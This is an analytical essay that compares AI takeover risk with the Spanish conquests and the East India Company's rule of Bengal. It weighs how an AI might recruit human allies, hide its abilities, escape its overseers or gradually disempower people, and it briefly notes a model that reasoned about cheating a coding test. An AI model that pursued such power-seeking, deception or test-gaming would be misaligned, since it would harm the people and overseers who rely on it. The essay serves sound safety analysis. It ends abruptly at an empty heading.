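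The military historian Bret Devereaux thinks the gap in weapons was much wider. In his view, a Roman or Han Chinese army from fifteen centuries earlier would have had many of the same advantages, including horses, metal weapons and disciplined formations, if it could have crossed the ocean. If he is right, Mexico and Peru do not show that a modest advantage in technology is enough. Afonso is a better example of winning with a modest advantage, because his opponents also had guns, armour and horses, though his ships were stronger.

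The evidence for superior cunning is also doubtful, because so much of it comes from the Spaniards. In a review of Restall's *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), the historian Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra reports that nearly every history of the conquest has followed Cortés's letters to his king. Restall thinks the Tlaxcalans chose the route to the capital and planned the massacre at Cholula, a city that had recently deserted them for the Aztecs. Cortés claimed the massacre as his own precaution against treachery. Restall also thinks that Moctezuma let some 250 battered Spaniards into Tenochtitlan to add them to his collection of curiosities, and that he was never their prisoner.

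That last idea is speculative, since Moctezuma left no account of his reasons, but no more so than the story that Cortés had a brilliant plan to rule millions of people through a hostage. According to HistoryNet, Restall considers Cortés a mediocre captain who was lucky to survive a civil war among native peoples.

The legend that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods has a similar origin. *Burying the White Gods* (2003), an article by the historian Camilla Townsend, traces an early printed version to Francisco López de Gómara, who had been Cortés's chaplain in Spain and had never seen the Americas. Kokotajlo also rejects the legend. Bernal Díaz, a foot soldier, wrote his own history in the 1560s to correct a flattering biography of Cortés, but he may also have wanted to raise the standing of ordinary soldiers like himself.

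After critics questioned his post, Kokotajlo used *Predictions questions about conquistadors* to record what he expected to find in a long history of the two conquests before he read it. He later graded his own predictions.

| Prediction | Confidence | His verdict after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without the epidemic | 80% | Yes, and possibly more than 50% |
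| The Aztecs knew less about Spanish weapons and tactics than the Spaniards knew about theirs | 80% | Yes |
| The Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Pizarro learned from Cortés's experience | 90% | Yes, he had even interviewed him |
| The epidemic later helped the Spaniards to keep control | 60% | Probably not |

The third row weakens his original explanation. He found good evidence that the Spaniards were better informed, but he could not tell whether they were shrewder. He was also surprised by how well the Aztecs gathered intelligence on Cortés from the moment he arrived. Guns mattered less than horses and steel armour, and the ships on the lake may have been essential.

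Kokotajlo read William Prescott's book from the 1840s. It belongs to the tradition that Dyck's historians are trying to replace, in which bold Europeans are the main actors and native peoples have secondary roles. A commenter recommended Restall, but Kokotajlo suspected from a summary that the newer books were more tendentious than Prescott's. So readers should not be very reassured by the note now at the top of his original post, which says that three big histories confirmed his claims.

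Kokotajlo argues that his conclusion is stronger if the Spaniards had no advantage in cunning, because they then won with fewer advantages. That would follow if nothing else had made up the difference. But the more the victory depended on Tlaxcalan armies pursuing their own aims, the less it shows about what 500 newcomers could achieve alone.

### Smallpox

Matthew Barnett, an early critic of this analogy who later objected to most AI risk analogies, argued that Old World diseases were the main reason for the Spanish victories. He pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, and that Africans had immunity that Indigenous Americans lacked. (Malaria also killed Europeans in Africa until they had quinine, so African immunity is not the only possible explanation for the difference.) He therefore thought the cases were a reason to worry about AI-made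 pandemics rather than small advantages in strategy.

In the first of his several answers, Kokotajlo supposed that disease had cut the strength of the American empires by 90 per cent. A force that seemed to have beaten an opponent 10,000 times its size would then have beaten one 1,000 times its size, which is still remarkable. Barnett replied that strength does not fall in proportion to population. An epidemic kills commanders, leaves fields untended and leads survivors to blame one another, so a society that loses 90 per cent of its people may lose nearly all its power to resist.

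Kokotajlo then doubted the 90 per cent figure. He thought the first epidemics had killed closer to half, much like the Black Death, and no band of adventurers took over a European kingdom after the Black Death. He also noted that smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. He limited his conclusion to periods of "chaos & disruption" but later withdrew the caveat.

The dates partly support each side. Smallpox broke out on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola in December 1518 and had killed a third of its remaining native people by the following May, according to Indigenous Mexico's *Smallpox Comes to the Americas (1507-1524)*. It did not reach central Mexico until 1520, after the Tlaxcalans had joined Cortés and he had lived in Tenochtitlan for months, so the epidemic cannot explain either. But the Aztecs drove him out before it reached their capital, and he won only after it had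 killed many of the defenders, including Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac.

Historians have disputed whether the Mexican smallpox epidemic was severe. Francis Brooks argued in an article that it was a mild attack of the kind that Europe often suffered. The demographer Robert McCaa responded in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1995). He found that sixteenth-century writers on the native population consistently described a steep fall and named epidemics as an important cause.

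Smallpox also gave Cortés political influence. In a passage included in *Demographic Catastrophe*, Virginia Tech's collection of sources for students, Bernal Díaz reports that when smallpox killed lords of allied towns, people came to Cortés to settle who should succeed them. Even an epidemic that struck both sides equally could help the one outsider whom several surviving factions accepted as a judge. Neither Kokotajlo's arithmetic nor Barnett's emphasis on Aztec losses accounts for this.

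In Peru, the epidemic came before the conquest. It probably caused the war between Atahualpa and Huáscar by killing their father and his chosen heir, and the war gave Pizarro allies. Kokotajlo replied, correctly, that civil wars are common without epidemics, but Pizarro needed one that had just split the empire he was about to enter.

Kokotajlo's remaining answer was that Afonso won without any help from disease. Barnett objected that Afonso took trading ports, not civilisations. Kokotajlo asked what difference that made, since Malacca was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than Afonso had.

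A thousand men can hold a coastal fortress if their own ships supply it, but they cannot collect taxes from millions of people inland. A commenter on *Predictions questions about conquistadors* described the Portuguese as one of many minor powers in the region, with nothing of note to show in Japan and even less in China. Afonso's is the only one of Kokotajlo's three cases without an epidemic, and also the only one in which the newcomers did not overthrow an empire. It shows that a small force can win battles against the odds without the help of disease, but not that it can overthrow an empire that way, as happened in Mexico.

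Restall treats allies as only part of the explanation. The news outlet ICT reports that he attributed the Aztec defeat to disease, political rivalries in the Valley of Mexico and Spanish steel.

### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denied that he had picked his cases to suit the conclusion. After thinking of Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that a third such conqueror must have existed at about the same time, which led him to Afonso. He also denied that the conquistadors had many failures and only a few successes. But looking for successful conquerors will not reveal those who failed, and there were many of them.

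| Expedition | Force | Local support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernández de Córdoba in Yucatán, 1517 | About 110 men | None | The Maya killed about half of them; he died of his wounds |
| Narváez in Florida, 1528 | About 400 men landed | None | Four survivors are known to have reached Mexico |
| Alvarado in Ecuador, 1534 | About 500 Spaniards | Native people he had forced to come | Many died in the snow; rivals had got there first |
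| Spaniards in southern Chile, 1550–1604 | A few hundred men at first | Some native auxiliaries | The Mapuche drove them north of the Biobío river |
| King Sebastian in Morocco, 1578 | About 17,000 men | A deposed sultan with few followers | The king died and his army was destroyed |

Pánfilo de Narváez marched inland from the west coast of Florida with about 300 men and sent his ships away. He had heard of gold among the Apalachee people, but he found villages, swamps and skilled archers. He had no emperor to seize and made no ally who could feed his men. They ate their horses, built rough boats and tried to sail along the coast to Mexico, and most drowned or starved. They had the same steel and royal backing as successful conquerors, and Narváez had already helped to conquer Cuba.

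Pedro de Alvarado both succeeded and failed as a conqueror. He fought at Tenochtitlan and then led the invasion of Guatemala, where his Tlaxcalan and other Nahua allies far outnumbered his Spaniards. In 1534 he tried to take the northern part of the Inca Empire. Dyck describes how he led his soldiers and enslaved native and African people across the snow-covered Andes, then found that Diego de Almagro, Pizarro's partner, had already claimed the area. Almagro's side also had thousands of warriors from the Cañari, a people who had suffered under the Incas. Alvarado had the same weapons and experience as in Guatemala, but he had no comparable allies and he arrived too late.

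The Mapuche of southern Chile had no capital to besiege and no ruler whose capture would have ended the war. They also had time to learn. One leader, Lautaro, had been a groom to the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, and knew what horses could and could not do. In 1553 he led the Mapuche to an important victory in which his men killed Valdivia. The Mapuche took up horses and long pikes, and in 1598 they killed another governor. Within six years the Spaniards had lost all seven of their towns south of the Biobío, and most Mapuche land stayed independent until the Chilean army occupied it in the 1880s. Epidemics also struck the Mapuche, so disease alone was not enough for conquest.

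The Incas also adapted, capturing horses and making Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder, as Dyck reports, citing R. Alan Covey's *Inca Apocalypse*. But by then Pizarro had native supporters and a base in Cuzco, whereas the Mapuche had adapted before the Spaniards were firmly established.

King Sebastian of Portugal had by far the largest army in the table and an ally who claimed the Moroccan throne. But the claimant brought few soldiers, and the reigning sultan had a larger army with cavalry, cannon and handguns. The Moroccans also knew the Portuguese well after fighting them for more than 150 years. Sebastian died without a direct heir, and two years later the king of Spain took over Portugal.

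These cases suggest that small forces won when they found strong local enemies of the existing ruler and a central authority they could capture, and struck before the defenders had learned how to fight them. Much better weapons helped, but Narváez had them in Florida and still lost. The pattern is only suggestive, because several of these conditions usually occurred together. A centralised empire tends to have both resentful subjects and a capital, so historians cannot easily separate their effects.

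### When conquerors fight one another

Narváez, who later failed in Florida, tried to arrest Cortés in 1520. Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, had authorised Cortés only to explore and trade, and he sent Narváez after him with an army about twice the size of Cortés's. Kokotajlo was astonished that conquerors could succeed while fighting their own side. He took this as evidence that competition among AI systems would not necessarily protect people.

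In Mexico the rivalry nearly ruined the Spaniards, because the massacre and the uprising happened while Cortés was away dealing with Narváez. But Cortés sent gold to some of Narváez's officers, then attacked him by surprise at night. Most of the defeated men joined Cortés, who gained more soldiers and horses than he had lost because of the attempt to stop him. Narváez's ships probably also brought smallpox.

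Fear of Velázquez may also have kept Cortés from turning back. A HistoryNet account of his first battles with the Tlaxcalans argues that withdrawal was his best military option but politically impossible, because he had defied the governor and would probably have been executed. His supporters on the coast might also have deserted him.

Some local rulers tried to play the Spaniards off against one another, although Kokotajlo wondered why none had. According to Spanish accounts, Moctezuma exchanged messages and gifts with Narváez without Cortés's knowledge. In Peru, Pizarro's party and Almagro's fought a civil war from 1537. After Almagro's side lost, Manco sheltered some of its fugitives at his stronghold in Vilcabamba. A few years later the fugitives stabbed him to death, apparently in the hope of a pardon.

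The invaders quarrelled over who would profit from the conquest. Velázquez did not want Mexico to remain independent, and Almagro wanted Cuzco for himself. A rival could have saved the Aztecs only if he had gained more from their independence than from ruling them, or if the Spaniards had fought each other long enough for the Aztecs to recover, but Cortés defeated Narváez in one night.

The narrower lesson for AI is that several systems can compete with each other and still leave people worse off, if they are competing for control over people or their resources. Kokotajlo goes further and expects AIs to coordinate well even while competing fiercely. The conquistadors are weak evidence for that, because they shared a language, a religion and a king who could reward or punish them, and AI systems may have nothing similar.

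### What carries over to AI

Kokotajlo writes that all three conquests succeeded more or less without support from home, which is hard to reconcile with his own numbers for Mexico. Cortés landed with about 500 men and lost several hundred in one night, yet he had about 1,000 Spaniards at the final siege. At least half of them, and probably most, must have arrived after he did, with Narváez or on later ships from the Caribbean and Spain. Pizarro also received reinforcements, and fleets sailed from Lisbon to India every year.

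The Aztecs could not stop reinforcements from reaching Cortés by sea. An AI system might gain reinforcements much faster than he did by running more copies of itself, but the copies would need computers and electricity that people supply. This makes an AI easier to isolate than the Spaniards were, as long as its owners notice the danger and want to cut it off. A company that earns money from every extra copy would be slow to notice the danger and reluctant to cut the AI off.

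Even the prospect of reinforcements helped the conquerors, who claimed to speak for a distant king with more soldiers to send. Cortés was bluffing, since the soldiers then on their way had orders to arrest him. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI could similarly tell people that every later system would give them the same advice, so they might as well make a deal with the first one. Unlike Moctezuma, people could check this claim by training another system differently and comparing the answers, though both systems might mislead them.

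An AI would not automatically have an advantage like the one disease gave the Spaniards. They did not create smallpox, and they had already survived exposure to it without trying to. An AI would also be immune to any germ, but it would have to make or release one deliberately. What happened to the Aztecs is not evidence that this is likely, which would have to come from biology and from what is known about the system's abilities and aims. An AI that still relied on people to run power stations would also have a reason not to kill them. The Spaniards similarly lost labour they wanted when native workers died.

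The search for local allies is the part of the three conquests most applicable to advanced AI. States and companies already compete, and a weaker one might accept help from an AI it does not fully understand because it fears a familiar enemy more, as Tlaxcala did when it accepted help from the Spaniards. It might also misjudge what the AI will want after the victory. An AI could gain allies this way without an army or advanced weapons.

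But the Spaniards wanted gold and power before they met any Tlaxcalans, whereas developers shape an AI's aims and can test and retrain it before anybody relies on it. The comparison works only if the AI acquires aims of its own, keeps them through testing and retraining, and pursues them consistently while serving people who want different things. If the AI instead does what its users intend, the user who wins is a more powerful human ruler, which is a serious danger but a different one from an AI gaining power for its own ends.

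The last difference concerns warning. According to *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, the Incas knew nothing of the Aztecs' fate when Pizarro arrived, while Pizarro had heard about it from Cortés in person. Moctezuma had more warning, and his scouts kept him well informed about where the Spaniards were. But as *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* points out, he could not tell who they were, how their weapons worked, whose authority they had or how many more would follow. Even with five centuries of hindsight, the essay could not identify his best response, since killing Cortés might have gained time or brought a larger army sooner.

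People have discussed dangerous AI for decades, and its developers can study it far more closely than Moctezuma could study a cannon. They are in a better position than he was if they can tell what a system can do before they depend on it, but in a similar one if the system hides its abilities or has ones they didn't expect. No other society has met a superintelligence and can warn them about it, as an Aztec refugee could have warned the Incas about the Spanish. Less capable systems that deceive their users or escape their controls may provide some of that warning, if later systems fail in similar ways.

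## How did a trading company come to rule its hosts?

The rulers of Bengal, the richest province of Mughal India, had about a century to work out who the English traders were, whereas Moctezuma had only months to do the same with the Spaniards. The East India Company, a private firm founded by London merchants in 1600, bought cloth in Bengal and paid in silver for generations before it overthrew the nawab, or ruler, in 1757. Eight years later it gained the right to collect the province's taxes.

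Some people compare AI systems to the Company, while others compare the firms that build AI to it. The Company's agents in India did things that its owners in London had not ordered and could not stop, and AI developers may face a similar problem with their systems.

### From warehouse to treasury

Writers who compare the Company with AI disagree about what powers it had at the start. In *The AI Raj*, a 2025 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the political scientist Allison Stanger says the charter of 1600 let the Company set up trading posts, negotiate and defend its commercial interests, and "Nothing more". The historian William Dalrymple, who has written four books about the Company, says the charter let it found colonies and wage war from the beginning. (His essay appeared in the New York Times in August 2026, and in the Indian newspaper DT Next as *How the world’s most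 powerful company was dismantled*.) According to Publishers Weekly's review of Dalrymple's book *The Anarchy*, the charter was ambiguous enough for later directors to claim authority over all English subjects in Asia. A charter of 1661 then explicitly allowed the Company to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. So the Company had some of the powers of a state long before it governed Bengal.

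The Company still needed the goodwill of Indian rulers. In the 1630s one of its agents, Francis Day, looked for a site near the weaving towns of south-east India where ships could anchor and the Company could build a fort (The Week, *From East India Company to Big Tech*, 2025). A local ruler who wanted the trade let him have the site that became Madras. When the Company used force against the Mughal Empire in 1686, it lost and had to apologise and pay a fine to get its trade back.

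The British East India Company's chance came when the Mughal Empire broke up. After the emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707, provincial governors became rulers in all but name, and in 1739 a Persian army sacked Delhi. In the south, the British and French companies fought each other in the 1740s and trained Indian soldiers, called sepoys, to fire in disciplined volleys. Rival princes began hiring these troops for their own wars, paying with cash or the taxes of a district.

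In 1756 a new nawab of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the Company's base at Calcutta after the Company strengthened its fortifications without his permission. Robert Clive retook the town with soldiers from Madras and a squadron of the Royal Navy. Meanwhile the Jagat Seths, Bengal's leading bankers, had fallen out with the nawab. They had long done business with the Company, whose silver they handled before it was minted into coin. They and a general named Mir Jafar plotted to replace the nawab and offered the Company a fortune for its help.

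At Plassey, in June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men and the nawab had perhaps 50,000. Mir Jafar and other conspirators commanded most of the nawab's army and kept it out of the fighting. About two dozen of the Company's men died. Mir Jafar became nawab, and Clive took £234,000 for himself.

A later nawab, Mir Qasim, tried to stop British merchants from trading tax-free on their own account. When war followed, he joined forces with the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam. The Company's army beat all three at Buxar in 1764, in a hard-fought battle that left more than 800 of the Company's men killed or wounded. In August 1765 Shah Alam granted the Company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, home to roughly 20 million people by Stanger's figure. Within a few years, according to an essay republished by the peace network TRANSCEND, 250 clerks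 and 20,000 locally recruited soldiers effectively ruled Bengal.

Most of the men who fought for the Company were Indian. The table uses figures that historians commonly give, all of them approximate.

| Force | Size | Indian soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Company army at Plassey, 1757 | 3,000 | 70% |
| Company army at Buxar, 1764 | 7,000 | nearly 90% |
| All British forces in India, early 1857 | 275,000 | 85% |

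Before the grant of 1765, the Company shipped silver to Bengal to pay for cloth. Afterwards it could buy the cloth with Bengal's own taxes and pay for more soldiers, who could conquer more territory to tax. Indian bankers lent it money for its wars because they could expect repayment from this revenue. This credit became more important as other Indian states caught up in weapons and drill. In 1780 the army of Mysore destroyed a Company force of nearly 4,000 men at Pollilur, but the Company could afford to replace it.

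The Company also gained territory by treaty. Under what the British called a subsidiary alliance, an Indian ruler paid for Company battalions to protect him and gave up much of his freedom to raise troops or deal with other powers. Hyderabad accepted such a treaty in 1798. Awadh fell behind with its payments and in 1801 had to hand over about half its land. By 1803 the Company had some 200,000 soldiers, about twice as many as the British Army, according to Dalrymple. Its London headquarters had as few as 35 staff for much of the previous century.

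The East India Company came to rule India through economic dependence and violence together. Local leaders came to depend on its commercial and political networks, but it also fought at Plassey and Buxar and built an army of 200,000. Modern Diplomacy's *The New East India Companies* (2026), which likens technology firms to the Company, understates the role of force when it claims that the Company governed "not through military conquests" but through this dependence. Christina Welsch (2022) notes that by the late eighteenth century it was already a cliché to say that the Company ruled "by the sword". She argues that its army was a political force in its own right, and that at times the Company's state came close to being a "stratocracy", a state ruled by its army. The Indian case therefore cannot show what dependence would have done without violence.

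### When AI systems are the Company

The history of Bengal supports Patel's reply to Erdil and Besiroglu that AI could work inside the human economy and still come to rule it. It also supports a stronger claim, because the Company gained power through its ties to the local economy. It hired its army in the local labour market, bankers who handled its silver brought it into their plot, and local farmers paid for its later wars. A European company that kept to its own island would not have had these soldiers, allies or funds.

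Erdil expects AIs eventually to do most of the work in the economy, and he agreed that they could probably take over if they somehow coordinated on that goal. But he argued that you can't infer from a gap in power what the stronger side will do. The United States could probably invade Guatemala but doesn't, because it would gain little. In his view, AIs that developed within human norms and rules would find those rules useful for coordinating with each other, and undermining the rules would hurt the AIs themselves. And if AIs already received almost all the income in the economy, they would have little left to take. Patel answered that the Company could also have gone on trading with the Mughals, but took over instead.

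Erdil's argument gives a reason to expect peace late in the process, when AIs already receive most income. If they receive 95 per cent of all income, seizing the rest makes them about 5 per cent richer. If they receive 20 per cent, seizing the rest makes them five times as rich, provided the fighting destroys nothing. The Company was much nearer the second position in 1757. Its trade was a small part of Bengal's economy, and the province's tax revenue was worth far more than the profit on cloth. With AI, the dangerous period would come earlier in the process, if AIs gained the power to take over while people still owned much that was worth taking.

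Even the late stage may not be safe, because a gain of 5 per cent is still worth taking if it means a loss of only 1 per cent. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers proposals to give AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that they have a stake in the rules. It argues that such rights support trade only while continued trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the deal. The paper adds that laws might still protect people who had lost all leverage, but only if they were enforced, either by another AI that cared about people or by a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

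The comparison also assumes that AIs would act together. The Company's men had one employer, one home country and a chain of command before they arrived. Erdil doubts that "all AIs" is a natural group, and has asked why the young people in an economy don't band together against the old. Patel replied that many AIs would be copies of one another, so they should find it easier to deal with each other than with people. That is plausible for copies of one system, but less so for systems from rival developers. The Company's history doesn't suggest that rivals would cooperate, since the British and French companies in India were enemies.

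Erdil thought his best argument was about what AIs want. He asked whether Patel could imagine present systems behaving like the Company, and said he had seen no evidence that greater intelligence would change their preferences. Patel mentioned an OpenAI paper in which a model, given a coding problem, reasoned openly about how to cheat the test. Erdil compared this to giving students an exam with the answers printed on the back. Cheating on a test is evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for, but it is very different from wanting to govern a province. The Company's officials, like the conquistadors, already wanted to get rich when they boarded their ships, so we can't infer from Bengal whether an AI would want anything comparable.

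Unlike an AI system, the Company also had a home country to support it. Clive had warships and a regiment of the British army with him, and the Company could always send to Britain for more officers and guns. The company or government that runs an AI system might support it in the same way, but then a human power would be backing the conquest.

### When AI firms are the Company

Stanger and Dalrymple worry about such human powers. Their comparison does not require AI to have aims of its own, because its makers have aims.

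The Company won the right to mint coins for the Crown 77 years after its charter, and control of Bengal's taxes after 165. Stanger thinks technology firms have compressed a similar change into months. Her main example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led in the United States government in 2025. It began with access to federal payment systems, supposedly to find waste, and within weeks there were reports that its staff could alter government databases. In her account, each gain in efficiency justifies the next transfer of authority. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard quotes her prediction of three routes: "algorithmic capture of information systems", the use of critical infrastructure as a weapon, and cryptocurrency that escapes public accountability. Stanger (2026) extends the argument to AI itself in *The AI stack’s architecture is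 a constitution. It’s being written without us*. She argues that as citizens come to read, deliberate and decide with the help of AI, the few firms that design it are in effect writing a constitution.

Dalrymple describes how the Company became entangled with the British state. In 1693 investigators found it had been using its own shares to buy influence with ministers and MPs. Later it backed friendly candidates, and around 40 per cent of MPs owned its stock. When it ran out of money in 1772, it was too important for Parliament to let it fail. The rescue included a law that let it ship its unsold tea directly to America, which led to the Boston Tea Party and helped bring on the American Revolution. Dalrymple sees the same entanglement in the technology industry's political spending and military contracts. He also cites Musk's refusal in 2022 to switch on Starlink, his satellite network,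 near Russian-occupied Crimea, which reportedly thwarted a Ukrainian naval drone attack.

The comparison holds only if a government comes to depend on a firm for something it cannot do itself or buy elsewhere, and the firm can use that dependence to escape control. Starlink in Ukraine fits this description well, but DOGE does not, because it was a government body whose authority came from the president, and Musk was out of government within months. Shah Alam, by contrast, could not take back the right to collect Bengal's taxes, because the Company had the army.

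Dalrymple's measure of size is also misleading. He notes that the chip maker Nvidia is worth over $5 trillion, about as much as Germany's gross domestic product. Market value reflects all the profits investors expect in future, while gross domestic product measures one year's output. By yearly sales, Nvidia would look far smaller.

Dalrymple's own evidence suggests that strong states are still more powerful than corporations. When Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, the president told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic has sued over the label. In China, the authorities cancelled Ant Group's stock market launch two days before trading was due to begin, after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators. The Week describes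 firms such as Nvidia as tools of American policy, much as the Company served the Crown. Dalrymple accepts that states can control corporations but doubts that today's governments have the nerve to do it.

The analogy is stronger for countries that use AI but do not make it. Kenyans and Ukrainians cannot vote in the country that regulates the leading AI firms, just as Bengalis could not vote for the Parliament that chartered the Company.

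The historian Joshua Ehrlich is more cautious. In an interview, Ehrlich and Venkat's *CASI Deep Dive*, he calls the Company a "company-state", a kind of body that no longer exists, and stops short of calling it the Google of its time. The Company badly needed to look legitimate to Parliament and to educated Indians, so it presented itself as a patron of learning and founded a college in Calcutta. The lesson Ehrlich draws is that critics who held it to those promises had more success than critics who said it could never keep them. AI firms also publish promises about safety and the public good, and Ehrlich's history suggests that outsiders can make some use of them, even if the firms made them for political reasons.

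### The directors and their distant servants

The Company's directors in London did not plan the conquest of Bengal. A letter took about six months to reach India and a reply took another six, so Clive could overthrow a nawab long before anyone in London could object. The directors also depended on their agents for nearly everything they knew about the country. The directors paid these agents low salaries and let them trade privately, which gave them reasons to start wars that might harm the Company as a whole. Within fifteen years of Plassey, many Company officials had come home rich, and the Company was asking for a loan.

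AI developers face a similar problem if they give a system a broad goal and it pursues a different one, or pursues the right one by means they would have forbidden. The comparison holds only if the system has different aims from its overseer, knows more than the overseer, and can act before the overseer reacts.

Parliament's attempts at control show how hard this was to fix.

The Regulating Act of 1773 put a governor-general in Calcutta over the Company's other territories and gave him a council to check him. Most of the council opposed the first governor-general, Warren Hastings, who later wounded one of them in a duel. The act also required the Company's government in Bombay to get Calcutta's approval before starting a war. In 1775 Bombay made a treaty with one side in a dispute among the Marathas, the strongest power in western India, and went to war without that approval. Calcutta condemned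 the treaty, but the directors in London, who stood to gain territory, approved of it.

In 1784 a second act set up a board through which ministers could supervise the Company, and declared schemes of conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy of this nation". The Company nevertheless went on to conquer most of India. Parliament impeached Hastings in 1788 and acquitted him seven years later. Edward Thurlow, who presided at the trial, remarked that corporations have "neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned". The Crown took over from the Company only in 1858, after the rebellion of 1857.

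The overseers' own interests were part of the trouble. After the Company won Bengal's taxes, shareholders voted themselves higher dividends, and from 1767 the government took £400,000 a year as its share. Both wanted the Company's agents to obey, but they also wanted the money that disobedient agents sent home. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022), which draws on the Company's archives, gives a more hopeful reading of the same years. According to ProMarket's summary, the Company's claims to govern challenged the English state, which responded by concentrating sovereign power in itself. This response eventually worked, but too late to help most of the people the Company had conquered.

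Developers have tools that the directors lacked. They can read an AI's messages as it writes them, test it thousands of times in invented situations, retrain it or switch it off. But while the directors struggled with slow news, an AI's overseers may struggle because it does too much too quickly for anyone to check. The directors also understood what their men wanted. An official hoped to retire to a country house in England, where the courts could reach him, and fear of disgrace kept some officials in line. No one knows what would deter an AI. Of the three comparisons, this one has the most practical use because it assumes the least about AI. It does not require the agent to want power, only that its aims differ a little from its owner's and that nobody is watching closely.

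### Losing influence without a battle

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control although nobody fights and no AI seeks power.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people reasonably well, and give two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems need people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards who will obey him. Kulveit and colleagues think this need protects people more than voting does, and that we overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

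If AI did the work, the people who do it now would no longer be needed. Governments that lived on income from AI could neglect their citizens, as Drago and Laine also fear, and police could not refuse an order if they were machines. This could happen without anyone intending it, because firms that replace their managers with better and cheaper AI outcompete the rest, and states that automate their armies frighten states that don't. Obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Making each AI do what its user asks is not enough either, because users are under pressure to hand over more to AI.

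Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but decide less and less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions in some ways flourish with modern tools but who have little influence over the states they live in. In the worse outcome, AIs outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks prosperous.

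The subsidiary alliances are the closest parallel in the Company's history to the process that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. Each treaty made sense to a ruler who feared his neighbours, and each left him less able to refuse the next demand. But these rulers also knew what had happened to those who fought the Company. The Company also continued to depend on Indians, including the sepoys in its own army who rebelled in 1857. The British defeated them, but the rebellion ended the Company's rule in India. People who had been replaced by AI could not strike or mutiny in this way, so *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a deeper loss of power than any the Company caused.

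Bengal also shows that a ruler's dependence on its subjects does not reliably protect them. The Company lived on the taxes of Bengal's farmers, yet it went on collecting them through the famine of 1769–70, in which millions of people died, perhaps a fifth of the population. The Company did suffer for neglecting the farmers, since the lost revenue helped bring it close to bankruptcy, but that came two years after the famine.

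*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum essay, makes the main objection. If AIs do what people want, handing decisions to them may be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and good AI advisers could increase our real control. It also suggests that people could respond to such problems as they arise. It offers a guess that these problems are about ten times less likely to cause a disaster than misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

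This is a good reply to the idea that people would drift into powerlessness without noticing, but a weaker one to the idea that competition would push them into it. An honest AI adviser could tell a company's board that every firm would be better off keeping people in charge, and the board might agree but still automate because its rivals were doing so. People would need to make agreements between firms and between states while governments still had a reason to listen. AI might help them do this, but most AI will be working for whoever can pay.

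Matthew Barnett, who had objected to the comparison with Cortés, also questioned whether the outcome would be bad. In a reply to Kulveit's forum post about the paper, he pointed out that economic growth often reduces some group's relative power. The aristocracy, for example, lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, and few people regret it. But that influence went to other people, and whether a similar shift to AIs could be welcome depends on whether AIs have interests that matter morally.

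Jedlička (2026), a social scientist, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include every feedback that makes matters worse and none that makes them better, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to react to what they think is coming, well before it arrives. Some already have. By Dalrymple's count, organised local opposition in America blocked or delayed 75 data-centre projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. The protesters could do this because the builders still needed land, electricity and permission from local officials.

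## When does a stronger society leave a weaker one independent?

Ege Erdil told Patel that the United States could invade Guatemala but would gain little. He also gave the example of North Sentinel Island, whose few inhabitants drive visitors away with bows and arrows. Erdil thinks AIs would have another reason to hold back, because breaking rules they share with people would harm their own interests.

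North Sentinel is one of the Andaman Islands, which belong to India. It has reefs, no harbour and little that outsiders want. But the British wanted the larger islands nearby, and in 1858 they founded a prison colony there. Measles, influenza and other diseases killed most of the several thousand Great Andamanese who lived on those islands, and only a few dozen remain. India now forbids anyone to approach North Sentinel, and it did not retaliate when the islanders killed an American missionary in 2018. So the islanders owe their independence partly to having little worth taking, as Erdil's argument implies, and partly to Indian law.

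A stronger country sometimes does not invade a weaker one because it has an easier way to get what it wants. The United States has not invaded Guatemala in modern times, but in 1954 the CIA organised the overthrow of its elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, whose land reform had taken land from an American fruit company.

Tamay Besiroglu gave a different reason to expect peace. War destroys things both sides want, so an AI able to defeat people would do better to negotiate. Patel answered that Qing China may have done better to settle the Opium Wars with Britain than to fight on, but it would have been better off never having met the British.

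Britain went to war in 1839 after Chinese officials destroyed opium that British merchants had smuggled in. In the treaty of 1842 China gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars. During a second war China also had to legalise the opium trade. It remained independent, though with much less control over its ports and courts. The example doesn't quite fit Besiroglu's argument, because China signed only after losing, whereas he expects the two sides to settle instead of fighting.

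Even so, Patel's distinction is sound, and *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* builds a model on it. The no-interaction baseline is what each side would have if the two had never met. The disagreement point is what each side gets if talks fail. A rational party will accept any deal better than its disagreement point, but a strong opponent can push that point far below the baseline.

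### What the weaker side can keep

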